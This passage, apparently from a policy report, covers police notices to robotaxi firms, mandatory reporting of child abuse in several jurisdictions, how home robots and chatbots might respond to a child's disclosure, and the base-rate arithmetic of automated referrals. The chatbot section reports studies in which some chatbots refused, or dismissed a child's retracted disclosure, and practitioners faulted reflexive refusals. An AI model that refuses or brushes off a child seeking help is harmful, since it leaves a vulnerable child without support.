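The company has 24 hours from receipt to send the notice to the DMV. Without the priority mark, it would have 72. The regulation on notices doesn't specify whether "receipt" means the moment the officer leaves the paper in the car or the moment an employee finds it. Those moments could be several hours apart. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* explains that a car with a parking ticket on its windscreen may keep carrying passengers until it returns to its depot at the end of the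 day. The company would be safest treating 16:00 as the time of receipt, since its remote staff already knew about the notice then.

After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to forward the notice of its own noncompliance. An officer who sees a violation without stopping the car must send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that forwards a notice late or not at all can lose its permit, but the DMV first has to find out that the notice exists. Requiring officers to send the DMV a direct copy in every case would be safer.

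The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what remedy is needed, if any, according to its spokesman in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. It can ask for video, sensor data and the braking and steering commands. It can also ask which software version the car was running and whether other cars have done the same thing. The last question matters most because the answer can show whether the officer saw a single mistake or a fault in the whole fleet.

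Suppose the company finds that low sun makes its cars misread certain traffic lights, and that this has happened six times. It can keep its cars away from those junctions in the late afternoon while it writes and tests an update. If the company determines that the fault is a safety defect, it must report the fault to NHTSA within five working days. If the DMV doesn't trust the temporary fix, it can restrict the cars' hours until it sees evidence that the update works. The regulation on notices doesn't require the DMV to tell the officer how the case ended.

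### Is a notice a real sanction?

A human driver who runs a red light in California pays a fine and gets a point on their driving record, and can lose their licence if they get enough points. A company that receives a notice pays nothing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Popular Science, calls the notice "an indirect mechanism to enforcement". Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the system to how regulators treat a polluting power plant. They record violations of the plant's permit and can eventually suspend the permit.

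Raifman's comparison is fair, but it means a notice is only as strong as the regulator's willingness to act on it. Evidence of that willingness since July 2026 is thin, and the DMV doesn't seem to have published how many notices police have issued or what happened afterwards. The freeway ban shows that the DMV will act quickly to restrict the largest company in the market. But in its public explanation the DMV cited the incidents and not any notices, so a widely shared video may have influenced the ban more than police notices did.

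Some critics would prefer fines, but San Francisco's experience with parking tickets suggests that small ones don't achieve much. Herger (2026), relying on a local news site, reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that Waymo received 8,309 tickets there between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and paid $957,008. That is about $115 a ticket, which for a company of this size is probably cheaper than finding somewhere legal to stop. The monthly average rose from about 350 tickets in 2025 to more than 600 in 2026, although the fleet was growing too.

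Larger fines for specific failures are more promising. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported in July that a San Francisco supervisor had proposed fining companies whose cars impede emergency crews. The state's own penalties for long obstructions begin in 2028. With fines, the DMV doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and disrupting thousands of people's journeys. But companies may also contest fines in court, and a company that expects to pay for every admission has less reason to be open about its mistakes.

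Even without a fine, a notice is a valuable record because it covers what crash reports miss, such as a car that ignores an officer's signal but hits nobody. To help people compare companies, the DMV could publish notices per million miles, since companies must already report their mileage every quarter. A company with 60 notices over 30 million miles would have a rate of two per million, while one with ten notices over a million miles would have a rate five times as high. The comparison would still need some care, because cars that drive mainly in busy city centres will meet more police officers than those that drive mostly in quiet suburbs.

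## Should a robot report suspected harm to a child?

Unlike a crash report or a police notice about a machine's actions, a report of suspected harm to a child concerns what a person may have done. With a home robot, that person may be the one who bought it. The company behind the robot often has little evidence beyond a passing remark by the child.

### Who has to report abuse

In the United States, states must have reporting laws to receive some federal child-protection funding, but each state writes its own. California lists the occupations whose members must report. Texas requires everyone to report, as do roughly a third of the states.

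England is introducing a duty to report child sexual abuse through the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to NSPCC's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026). The duty isn't in force yet, and in *Offences against Children*, Home Office minister Jones (2026) expected it to begin no earlier than 12 months after the Act became law. Ireland has had a broader duty since December 2017.

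| | California | Texas | England (from 2027 at the earliest) | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | People in listed occupations | Anyone | Adults in certain roles with children | People in listed occupations |
| Harm covered | Physical and sexual abuse, and neglect | Abuse and neglect | Sexual abuse only | Sexual abuse, and other ill-treatment or neglect above a threshold of seriousness |
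| Penalty for failing to report | Up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | No criminal penalty, but the person may lose the right to work with children | No criminal penalty under the reporting law |

These differences matter when a child tells a teacher that her father hits her. A teacher in California would probably have to report it. But every US state allows parents some physical discipline, so the teacher has to judge whether the remark suggests something worse. An Irish teacher would have to report it if what the child described was serious enough. England's new duty wouldn't apply, because the child hasn't described sexual abuse, but her teacher would still have to follow the school's ordinary safeguarding procedures.

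According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, people in relevant roles in England will have to report child sexual abuse if they witness it or if a child or an abuser tells them about it. They must notify the police or the local authority as soon as reasonably practicable, but can wait up to seven days if reporting sooner would put a child's life at risk. One report per incident is enough, so a new teacher can leave it to the school's safeguarding lead after confirming that the lead will make the report. In Texas, by contrast, a professional can't delegate the report.

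### Why the duty falls on people

The English Bill placed the duty to report on "a person aged 18 or over", according to a comparison of drafts by the campaign group Mandate Now (2025). A robot isn't a person in law, and no court or regulator could usefully punish it for failing to report.

A teacher who hears a worrying remark may know that the child has come to school with bruises twice this term, or that she makes up stories about everyone. Legal standards such as "reasonable suspicion" rely on this kind of knowledge. A robot may have months of recordings, but its software may not be able to weigh them as a teacher would.

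Lawmakers could instead require the operator to report. US federal law similarly requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. That duty mainly covers images and some sexual offences, so it wouldn't apply to a child's remark that a parent hits her. Extending it to such remarks would give companies a clear rule, but it would also encourage them to report every doubtful remark, because they could be penalised for failing to report, while most of the harm from false reports would fall on families.

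### When staff read the recordings

Suppose a contractor checks audio clips to improve a home robot's speech recognition and hears the girl's remark. In Texas the contractor probably has to report it, because the law there requires everyone to report suspected harm to a child. In California the duty to report probably depends on the contractor's occupation. The state's list of people who must report includes those who repair computers or process photographs, but their duty covers sexual images of children that they come across at work. It doesn't obviously extend to someone who checks audio.

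In England, the duty will depend on whether the contractor is doing a "relevant activity". The law firm Weightmans' *The Crime and Policing Bill 2025* explains that the Bill's definition combined regulated activity, an existing legal list of work with children, with some positions of trust. The people covered include teachers, careers advisers and social workers. Regulated activity also includes moderating certain public online services meant mainly for children, but a private conversation in a family's kitchen doesn't easily fit that description. Someone who tutors or counsels children through the robot is much more likely to be covered.

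The answer could change without a new Act. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers add activities to the list by regulation, and they could use this power to cover people who review children's conversations with machines. The *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that an amendment the government tabled in February 2026 would let it issue guidance on the duty without a parliamentary procedure. In May, the NSPCC expected detailed guidance before the duty takes effect.

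A manager who tells staff to ignore such remarks may run a greater legal risk than the staff do. The English Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to try to stop someone from making a report that the duty requires. Anyone can commit the offence, but only where someone had a duty to report. A manager could therefore commit it by silencing a robot's human tutor, but perhaps not by silencing an audio labeller.

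If the duty depends on what staff read, a company can avoid it by making sure that nobody reads anything. Many parents would welcome that for privacy reasons. A reviewer may also work abroad, as some of Waymo's remote assistants do, where the reporting law of the child's home state may not apply to them. Operators shouldn't let reporting depend on whether the law binds each worker. A contract can require every reviewer, wherever they are, to pass a suspected disclosure to a named safeguarding specialist in the company on the same day.

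### Do children tell robots what they don't tell adults?

The intrusion is easier to justify if children tell robots more than they tell adults. There is some evidence that they do, but it comes from small studies, and none of the studies below was about abuse at home.

In 2022, researchers at the University of Cambridge had a small humanoid robot called Nao talk to 28 children aged 8 to 13 for about 45 minutes each. It asked about happy and sad memories, showed them pictures to interpret, and asked questions from standard questionnaires about mood and anxiety. The children and their parents had also answered questionnaires online. Children who showed signs of possible wellbeing problems gave more negative answers to the robot than they had online. This suggests a robot may pick up distress that a form misses. The study had no human interviewer, however, so it can't show whether children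 would rather tell a robot than a person they trust.

Researchers at Mississippi State University compared human and robot interviewers in interviews with children about bullying at school. About 60 children aged 8 to 12 each spent half an hour with a man, a woman, or a humanoid robot presented as male or female, according to *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018). Each type of interviewer saw roughly 15 children. The children who spoke to a robot were more likely to report that classmates got teased about their looks. With so few children and many questions, a difference on one topic may be due to chance.

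The children's explanations may be more useful than the counts. When the researchers asked about the interviewer, some children said the robot wouldn't share what they had told it, or wouldn't judge them as people do. Others found it more attentive than a human. Because these comments were spontaneous, they don't show how common each belief was.

By contrast, an earlier study at the University of Hertfordshire, in 2013, found that 21 children aged 7 to 9 gave similar information when interviewed by a person and by a child-sized robot called Kaspar. A robot might therefore do no better than a skilled adult, though it could still help a child who has no such adult nearby.

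Children in danger may also differ from those who take part in research. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) notes that most studies of this kind involve typically developing children in controlled settings. It focuses on children with a language disorder and children from families forced to migrate. A robot could easily misunderstand a child in either group, especially if its speech recognition was trained mostly on fluent speakers of one language.

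The comments from Mississippi raise the possibility that some children confide in a robot because they think it keeps secrets. If so, a robot that passes on what they tell it has exploited a false belief. But if the robot warns them first, some may stay silent. A child should still know the truth, and the best time to explain it is probably when she first uses the robot, in words such as "if someone is hurting you, I may need to get a person to help". Whatever the wording, a parent who is hurting her may hear it too and warn her not to talk to the robot.

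### What AI models do with a disclosure

Robots increasingly use the same kinds of language model as chatbots, so tests of chatbots give some idea of how a robot might reply. The companies that build these systems test and filter them with safety taxonomies, lists of the harms to look for. In November 2026, Egal and Taskin checked 17 taxonomies and child-safety tests for a category that would cover a child who reports abuse (*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, 2026).

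None of the 144 categories clear enough to classify was about harm that another person was doing to the user. Of these, 104 concerned the model's output, such as text that encourages violence, and 25 concerned what the user intended. Only 15 concerned the user's own situation, and ten of those were about harm from the AI system, such as emotional dependence. Child abuse appears in many of the lists, but as something the model mustn't produce or help with. A filter that reacts to the topic could therefore block a child's request for help.

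Egal and Taskin then wrote five messages based on research into how children disclose abuse, and sent them to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. In one, a child mentions harm at home while asking for homework help. In another, the child reports violence and then takes it back. None of the 30 replies earned the top mark, which required an open question that doesn't suggest an answer. Specialists in interviewing children recommend asking this kind of question after a partial disclosure.

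In a study of six chatbots, all six recognised the harm when a child asked how to keep a friend's abuse secret. They did much worse when the child mentioned their own trouble in passing. When the child took the report back, three still treated it as significant and three accepted that it was nothing much. The study's thirty replies are too few to rank the products, and the two researchers marked the replies themselves. The results are still worrying for home robots, because children often disclose abuse indirectly and a little at a time.

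A model can also recognise the harm and give bad advice. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable children, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. They showed each practitioner two or three invented messages from children, with a pair of chatbot replies to each. The practitioners strongly criticised refusals, because a child who has finally asked for help may conclude that there isn't any. Most wanted chatbots to lead the child to a person.

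The practitioners disagreed about who that person should be. In one scenario, a chatbot told the child to speak to her mother, which one practitioner endorsed and another considered very dangerous. One practitioner warned that telling children that school staff are mandated reporters, though accurate, would probably scare them off. Another thought that children would back away from words like "abuse" even when the words fitted. These are experienced people's opinions about single replies to invented messages, and nobody has measured what real children do after reading such replies. The opinions are still a better guide for a robot's designers than a rule that counts every refusal as safe.

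### A place in the safeguarding team

Two studies address the robot's role more directly. In *Expert Insights on Robots for Safeguarding Children* (Levinson, Abbasi and colleagues, 2024), eight specialists in robotics, child technology, psychology and psychiatry agreed that robots shouldn't be responsible for judgement calls about a child's safety, but they also saw ways a robot could be a valuable addition to the safeguarding team. Eight people are too few to establish a professional consensus, and the fields listed don't include policing or social work, whose members would have to act on a robot's reports.

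Their position is sensible, but the robot still has to make some judgments. A child may speak to it hundreds of times a day, and its software has to select the few remarks that a person should hear. If it selects too many, strangers will be listening to much of the family's life. The robot can reasonably decide whether a person should review a remark, but that person, and then the authorities, should decide whether it suggests abuse.

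In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) ran workshops at a science museum in Indiana with a table-top robot called Haru, asking families what it may tell other people. Eight families took part, and the analysis covers six. Parents and children first answered questions separately about everyday situations, such as whether Haru may tell a teacher which maths problems a child got wrong, and then had to agree on an answer.

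Before they talked, parents and children gave the same answer about half the time, and children were much more willing to say yes. Their joint answers were closer to the parents' first answers. All the families rejected outright the idea that Haru might tell a toy company what a child wanted. Several parents also disliked the idea of Haru reporting to them. When asked whether it could reveal that a girl had eaten an extra cookie, one mother answered, "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." She wanted to hear it from her daughter, and worried that the robot's version might differ from the child's.

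The cookie example is far less serious than a beating, and the workshop included no questions about abuse. The same parents might well want a robot to speak up if a babysitter hurt their child. But the study does show a problem with letting households choose what the robot may share. The choice will mostly reflect the parents' wishes, including those of a parent whom the robot might need to report.

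### Five ways to respond to one child

An eight-year-old practising her spelling with a home robot might get a word wrong and tell the robot that her father hits her when she makes mistakes. The robot could respond in five ways, and each has to work if her father owns the robot, if she misspoke, and if she is in immediate danger.

| Response | Her father owns the robot | She misspoke | Danger is immediate |
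|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the confidence | He may still find the recording | The family is left alone | Nobody comes |
| Encourage her to tell someone | Can work if she can reach a safe adult | She can explain herself to that adult | Too slow |
| Tell a parent | May alert the person who hit her | A safe parent may clear it up | May increase the danger |
| Pass it to a trained reviewer | Works if he can't see or block the message | The reviewer can replay the audio | Works only if someone answers at once |
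| Report directly to an authority | Works if he can't see or block the report | May lead to an investigation over nothing | Usually the fastest |

Keeping her secret respects her wishes and may keep her talking, which matters if she is only testing whether the robot is safe to talk to. But the operator can't honestly promise secrecy, because American privacy law gives parents the right to review personal information that an online service has collected from a child under 13. The father might read the conversation and be the only adult who knew what she had said.

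Encouraging the child to tell someone should be part of almost any response, because it gives her some control and brings in a person who may know her. The robot could ask whether there is a grown-up she likes talking to, perhaps a teacher or an aunt, and offer the number of a children's helpline. This encouragement is weak as the only response, because an eight-year-old may not dare to tell anyone, and in the school holidays she may see few adults outside the house.

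Telling a parent is the easiest option to build, since the operator already has the parents' contact details, but it is also the most dangerous default. Egal and Taskin point out that notifying a parent isn't neutral if that parent may be the source of the harm. Telling the other parent instead doesn't solve this, because the robot can't determine whether that parent is safe to tell or is also afraid of the suspected abuser. Telling a parent makes more sense when the child accuses someone outside the home, such as a sports coach.

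Passing the remark to a trained reviewer reduces the family's privacy somewhat but protects the family from the robot's mistakes. Suppose the girl said "Dad hid me" about a game of hide-and-seek, and the software transcribed "hid" as "hit". A person who listens to the clip can quickly correct the error. The reviewer's decision is harder if she did say "hit" and then adds that she was joking. Children who have told the truth about abuse often take it back, so the reviewer shouldn't close the case on the basis of her retraction alone. The reviewer needs training in child protection, which an ordinary customer-support agent doesn't have.

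A robot that reports suspected harm directly to an agency avoids delay, and no manager at the company can suppress the report. But the agency would receive a transcript from a machine and have nobody to question about it. If the robot is widely used, even a small error rate could also produce many false referrals.

In the ordinary case, the robot should therefore stay with the child, encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts, and pass the remark to a trained reviewer outside the household. The reviewer decides whether to make a referral, following the law where the child lives. The robot can ask one open question, such as "what happened?", but shouldn't interview her further. Repeated or leading questions can change what a child remembers, and a court may later distrust her account.

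Because her father owns the robot, the alert mustn't appear in the app on his phone, and the robot shouldn't suddenly go silent or display a warning that he could notice. He can also unplug it, so the company should send the remark as soon as the software flags it, rather than overnight with the other data. The company should also keep the original audio, because a summary such as "child reports family conflict" could hide either a serious disclosure or a mishearing.

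If the girl adds that her father is coming up the stairs with a belt, there may be no time for review. The robot or the operator should call the emergency services at once, while a reviewer joins the call. In the United States, a reviewer in Ohio who dials 911 about a child in Oregon will normally reach a call centre in Ohio, so the operator needs to have ready an up-to-date address for each robot and a direct number for the call centre that serves it.

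### Blocking an adult or unlocking a door

A robot that reports suspected harm leaves the response to an authority, but one that steps between a father and his daughter has responded itself and can't undo that if it was mistaken.

English and American law allow people to use reasonable force to protect someone else from an attack. Courts judge such cases largely by what the person believed was happening, and it isn't clear how they would apply that test to a robot. The operator could face claims if its robot injured the adult or trapped them in a room. Even the police have only limited power to keep a child away from a parent, and it would be strange to give a household robot more. In England, officers can take a child into protection for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable cause to believe the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. A longer separation needs a court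 order or the parents' agreement.

The robot could also misread what it sees. A father who yanks his daughter's arm may be hurting her or pulling her away from a hot stove. In the ASIMOV-2.0 tests, even the best model misjudged the safety of an action in about a quarter of scenarios, although the scenarios came with a written description. In a kitchen, the robot would have to judge from a second or two of video without one.

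A robot's strength is also a problem. Robots in the gentler class of the industrial standard push with at most 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, so an angry adult could shove one aside. A robot strong enough to hold the adult back could crush the child if she got between them, and a humanoid could fall on her.

For now, the case for letting a home robot physically restrain an adult is weak. Supporters argue that almost any action is better than none when a child is about to die, which is a serious argument for an extreme case. But to act on it, a company would have to put a robot that can overpower an adult into every home, where the opportunities for error would vastly outnumber the rescues. The robot can instead call for help, keep the line open and move aside so that the child can get past. It is uncertain whether the robot should announce that the police are coming,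 since this might stop an attacker or enrage him. Child-protection specialists should decide this before the company sells the robot.

Unlocking a door can put a child at risk, even though it takes no force. A six-year-old who leaves the house at night may walk into traffic. A stranger could also coach a child online to tell the robot that she is in danger, so that it lets him in. It is therefore reasonable for the robot to leave doors locked unless someone has decided in advance when they should be opened. In a fire, for example, the doors should open. If the police arrive, someone at the operator can verify who they are and release the lock.

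The robot should also refuse to take part in the harm. If the father orders it to hold the girl still or carry her back to a room she has fled, it can decline without judging the whole situation. The father can still act, but without the robot's help.

### Children alone in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already carry teenagers without an adult on board. In July 2025, Waymo opened accounts for 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix, Arizona. A parent must link the teenager's account to their own and can follow the trip. Specially trained support staff answer the teenager's calls and can contact the parent if necessary. At the time, Waymo's California service required anyone under 18 to ride with an adult.

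Rules for human drivers don't transfer easily to driverless trips by unaccompanied children. California requires extra background checks for drivers of ride services that mainly carry such children. A driverless car has no driver to check, but a remote employee may see the child on camera, talk to them and direct the car. Regulators could apply the same checks to those employees. They could also set a time limit for answering a child's call, since California's 30-second limit was written for calls from emergency officials.

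The support agent's job is clear in the simplest emergencies. If a 14-year-old has an asthma attack in the car, the agent calls an ambulance, using the trip data to give the exact location, and stops the car where the crew can reach it. The agent then calls the parent, who is the right person to tell.

A girl riding home in a driverless car might call a support agent and say she is afraid of her stepfather, who is waiting for her there. He may also hold the linked account and be watching the car on his phone. The agent shouldn't let the trip finish as planned, but sending the car elsewhere without her consent would frighten her more. The agent can offer to stop at a well-lit place with staff, such as a hospital entrance, and ask the police to meet the car there. Waymo and its competitors would need a way to pause the stepfather's view of the trip. Hiding a child from a guardian is a serious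 step, so a senior employee should approve it, and it should last only until the police arrive.

The agent may have a legal duty to report what she said, but this is debatable. Arizona's list of mandated reporters includes anyone responsible for a child's care or treatment. An agent who looks after a lone teenager over a voice link for 20 minutes might fit that description, or a court might decide that selling a ride isn't care. The company can avoid the uncertainty by treating its agents as if the duty applied.

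Operators also have to deal with children who shouldn't be in the car. Suppose a mother orders a ride on her own account and puts her seven-year-old in it alone, and the cabin camera shows this after the car has set off. The company's terms may forbid the trip, but ending it at the next kerb would leave a small child on an unfamiliar street. The agent should stay on the line with the child and call the mother. The car can then take the child back to her, or on to an adult whose identity the agent has checked. If neither can meet the car, it should stop somewhere safe with its doors closed while the agent calls the police.

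## How accurate must a machine be before it contacts the authorities?

A home robot would hear far more harmless remarks than disclosures of abuse, so even one that is rarely wrong could send child-protection agencies mostly false referrals. Nobody seems to have measured how well a robot recognises abuse in a real home. The calculation below therefore uses invented numbers, and the real systems discussed after it do different jobs, such as detecting car crashes or finding illegal images.

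### Why rare events defeat accurate detectors

Suppose a company has robots in 100,000 homes with children, and reportable harm is happening in 2% of them, or 2,000 homes. Over a year, the robots detect the harm in 90% of these homes and refer each home once, which produces 1,800 true referrals. In each of the other 98,000 homes, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% a week. Over 52 weeks, that produces about 5,100 false referrals, so only about 26% of referrals are right.

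At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a week, a robot would raise a false alarm about a family in which nothing is wrong once every 19 years, on average. But there are 49 such families for every family with reportable harm, so this rate would produce about 2.5 false alarms a year for every family with reportable harm.

The share of referrals that are right is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)nf)

where h is the share of homes with reportable harm, s the share of those homes that the robots detect, n the number of checks a year and f the chance of a false alarm at each check. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most:

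| Assumption | True referrals | False referrals | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,800 | 5,096 | 26% |
| The robots detect every home with reportable harm | 2,000 | 5,096 | 28% |
| Harm is happening in 0.2% of homes | 180 | 5,190 | 3% |
| The robots check daily, with the same false-alarm rate per check | 1,800 | 35,770 | 5% |
| The false-alarm rate is 0.01% a week | 1,800 | 510 | 78% |

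Reducing false alarms raises the share of referrals that are right far more than improving the detection of real harm does. For nine referrals in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.004% a week, or one false alarm per home every 490 years. A claim that a robot is "99.9% accurate" means little unless the company says whether the figure applies to a remark, a day or a year.

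False alarms would probably cluster in homes where people shout at video games, or where the software often mishears a child with a speech disorder. Some families might then face repeated false referrals, and an agency could easily take the repetition as a sign of real trouble.

### Phones that call for help after a crash

Apple introduced Crash Detection on iPhones and watches in September 2022. If a device senses what seems to be a severe car crash, it sounds an alarm. If the owner doesn't respond, it calls the emergency services with a recorded message and a location.

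That winter, many of the automatic crash calls came from skiers who had fallen over. Summit County in Colorado, which has several ski resorts, received 111 in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Dispatchers called back, and when nobody answered, ski patrollers went to look. The centre's interim director said the calls were desensitising her staff a little.

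Smaller places had less capacity to absorb false calls. In Cook County, Minnesota, where one dispatcher is on duty at a time, the sheriff counted 155 false calls and estimated that they had taken nearly 30 hours of work, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. That is about 12 minutes a call. In British Columbia, one alert sent a search team on a 40-minute helicopter flight to an unharmed snowmobiler. The team's manager put the cost at $10,000, according to iPhone in Canada's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection Also Triggering False Emergency Calls in Canada*.

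Apple developed its crash-detection feature with more than a million hours of driving and crash data, according to MacRumors (2023). Ski slopes and roller coasters are very different settings from roads. An Ohio emergency centre received 12 calls in three weeks from phones on an amusement park ride (WCPO, 2022). A home robot could have similar trouble with a pillow fight or a child rehearsing a school play.

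It is hard to tell how much Apple's changes helped. The company released software updates in December 2022, and CBC (2023) reported in June 2023 that they seemed to have corrected the problem. But Summit County had received more calls in January than in December, perhaps because more people were skiing or because many owners had not installed the updates. Apple has also given owners longer to cancel. In early 2023 the device waited 20 seconds before calling, and Obozrevatel's *Функция iPhone и Apple Watch может спасти жизнь*, citing Apple, now gives a total of 40 seconds.

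False alarms continue, though for other reasons. A rural fire department in Manitoba received four crash alerts in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 so far in 2026, according to HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge*. Only four of the 12 alerts in 2026, or a third, were genuine. This is close to the 26% in the invented example, although 12 alerts are too few to establish a rate. The false alarms typically come from phones left on the roofs of cars. The department no longer sends a full crew to crash alerts, so a real crash victim may get a smaller first response.

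The fire chief still wants people to keep the feature on. One of the genuine alerts came from a fiery collision between two lorries, and his crew was on the road before anyone dialled 911. AppleInsider reported that dispatchers in Utah gave skiers the same advice in 2022, because a skier who hits a tree may lie unconscious where nobody can see them. A system that is wrong two times in three can be worth having if a person can check its alerts quickly and a false one does little harm. A skier can clear up a false alert when the dispatcher calls back, but a family can't end a child abuse investigation so easily.

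### Bulk reports of child exploitation

American online services must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes the reports on to police. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a change that lets companies combine related reports, so the lower number doesn't show that abuse declined.

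OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports from the company for the first half of 2026. An earlier OpenAI report explains that several of the company's reports may concern the same user or image, and that supplements to old reports count as new ones. The total therefore doesn't show how many offenders or children were involved.

Platforms have an easier task than a home robot would, because they can compare an uploaded picture with digital fingerprints of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. A robot would have no such reference for judging a child's remark.

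Even so, many reports are of little use to police. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 tips from NCMEC in 2024 and found that roughly 48% did not concern a crime under German law. Some of the images may have been illegal in the United States but not in Germany, so these tips were not necessarily all mistakes. The same year, Stanford researchers found that American officers struggled to pick out the urgent reports, partly because companies often left out information that would help identify a suspect or victim.

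Police have continued to complain as companies automate more of the work. In early 2026, an investigator from New Mexico's child-exploitation task force testified in the state's case against Meta that many of the company's tips were junk. NCMEC also complained about Amazon, which had sent it a very large number of reports in 2025 about images found in AI training data. Investigators couldn't act on the reports because they didn't identify where the images came from. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanning to catch too much.

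Reporting when in doubt makes sense for the company, since the law penalises it for failing to report but not for sending a useless tip. Police may then have to read hundreds of reports to find one that involves a child in danger.

### What "unsubstantiated" means

People who report families also appear to be wrong most of the time. American child-protection agencies received about 4.4 million referrals in 2023 and screened out roughly half without an investigation. About 3.1 million children received an investigation or another response, and the agencies classed about 546,000 (18%) of them as victims.

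A robot with 26% of its referrals right is not necessarily more accurate than teachers and doctors, whose figure is 18%. The 26% counts homes where harm really happened, which is known only because the example is invented, while the 18% counts children for whom an agency found enough evidence.

"Unsubstantiated" means the evidence did not meet the legal standard, which in many states requires abuse to be more likely than not. Evidence of real abuse may fall short because a frightened child denies everything to a stranger, or because bruises fade before the visit. Many states also handle lower-risk families through a separate process that offers help and makes no finding of abuse. The children in those families are counted in the other 82%, whether or not they were abused.

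Research supports caution about treating unsubstantiated reports as false. Hussey and colleagues (2005) followed American children whose families had been reported, and found few differences in behaviour and development between those with substantiated and unsubstantiated reports. In a national Canadian study from 1998, caseworkers judged only 4% of reports to be deliberately false. Honest mistakes are more common, but the number of unsubstantiated reports is not a measure of them.

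A robot company could be tempted to train its software on agencies' findings and mark each unsubstantiated referral as an error. The software might then learn to ignore children who take back a true account of abuse.

### Harm from false referrals and harm from missed ones

After a false referral, investigators may interview the child at school, question relatives and neighbours, and sometimes have the child medically examined. The parents may spend weeks afraid of losing their children. Some may avoid doctors or teachers afterwards, leaving the child with fewer adults who might notice a real problem. Some groups would bear more of these harms than others. Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 37% of American children, and 53% of Black children, are the subject of a child-protection investigation before they turn 18.

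In a well-known case from 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company reported him. Police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account, and he lost his email and years of family photographs.

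A missed referral can be far worse than a mistaken one. By official estimates, about 2,000 children die from abuse or neglect in the United States each year, and many more live with violence for years. If a robot fails to report a family, a teacher or neighbour may still do so later. A missed referral does more damage if people assume that the robot would have reported any abuse.

Suppose stricter software cuts the robot's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% a week but detects only 60% of the homes with reportable harm instead of 90%. It sends 1,200 true referrals and about 510 false ones, so 70% are right. Compared with the looser software, it spares families about 4,590 false referrals but misses another 600 homes where a child is being harmed. The looser software is better if a missed referral does more than about eight times as much harm as a false one.

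Many people would say that leaving a beaten child at home is more than eight times as bad as a needless visit from a social worker. This is the best argument for accepting many false referrals, and the fact that most referrals would be wrong does not refute it.

However, the comparison assumes that agencies handle each referral equally well no matter how many they receive. If ten million American homes had the looser robots, the robots would send about 690,000 referrals a year, adding roughly 16% to the national total. Without more staff, investigators would have less time for every family, including those reported by a teacher who had seen bruises on a child. False referrals would therefore also harm some children who had not been falsely reported.

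### Who should send the report?

The calculation changes if the robot's alert doesn't go straight to an agency. A company can ask the user to confirm the alert, send it automatically, or have a person review it.

User confirmation works well when the user is the one who needs help. The crash-detecting phone calls emergency services if its owner doesn't respond, since an unconscious driver can't press a button. This method fails when the owner doesn't notice the alarm, which is why skiers with phones deep in padded clothing caused so many false calls. A robot could use the same method for an elderly person who has fallen, but not for suspected abuse, because the abuser or a frightened child could cancel the alert.

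Automatic alerts are justified when minutes count and the authority can easily check them, as with a crash or a child screaming for help. For less urgent suspicions, speed matters little and the agency would receive all 5,096 false referrals. Automatic reports can also slow police down. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported without an employee viewing them.

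Human review removes many of the false alerts before they reach the agency. Suppose trained reviewers reject 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly reject 5% of the true ones. The agency then receives 1,710 true referrals and about 510 false ones, so 77% of referrals are correct. Missed homes rise from 200 to 290, still far fewer than with the stricter software.

Reviewing the alerts from 100,000 homes, at 15 minutes each, would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Covering nights and weekends would take four or five people. The loss of privacy is probably a bigger problem than the staffing, because strangers would listen to about 5,000 recordings of families who had done nothing reportable. Reviewers who know that three in four alerts are false may also start to dismiss them too quickly, as the Colorado dispatchers feared.

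The required accuracy should depend on who receives the alert. A robot that is right a quarter of the time may be accurate enough to alert a reviewer, but not to send a social worker to a family's home.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Human review also fails if the reviewers apply the wrong test. The best-known example involves ChatGPT, which has no body, and is about a user who threatened others rather than about a child at risk at home.

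In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, for possible violent intentions. Staff reviewed and banned the account. They considered telling the police but decided against it, the company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees saw the material and some wanted to call the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people, most of them children at the local secondary school.

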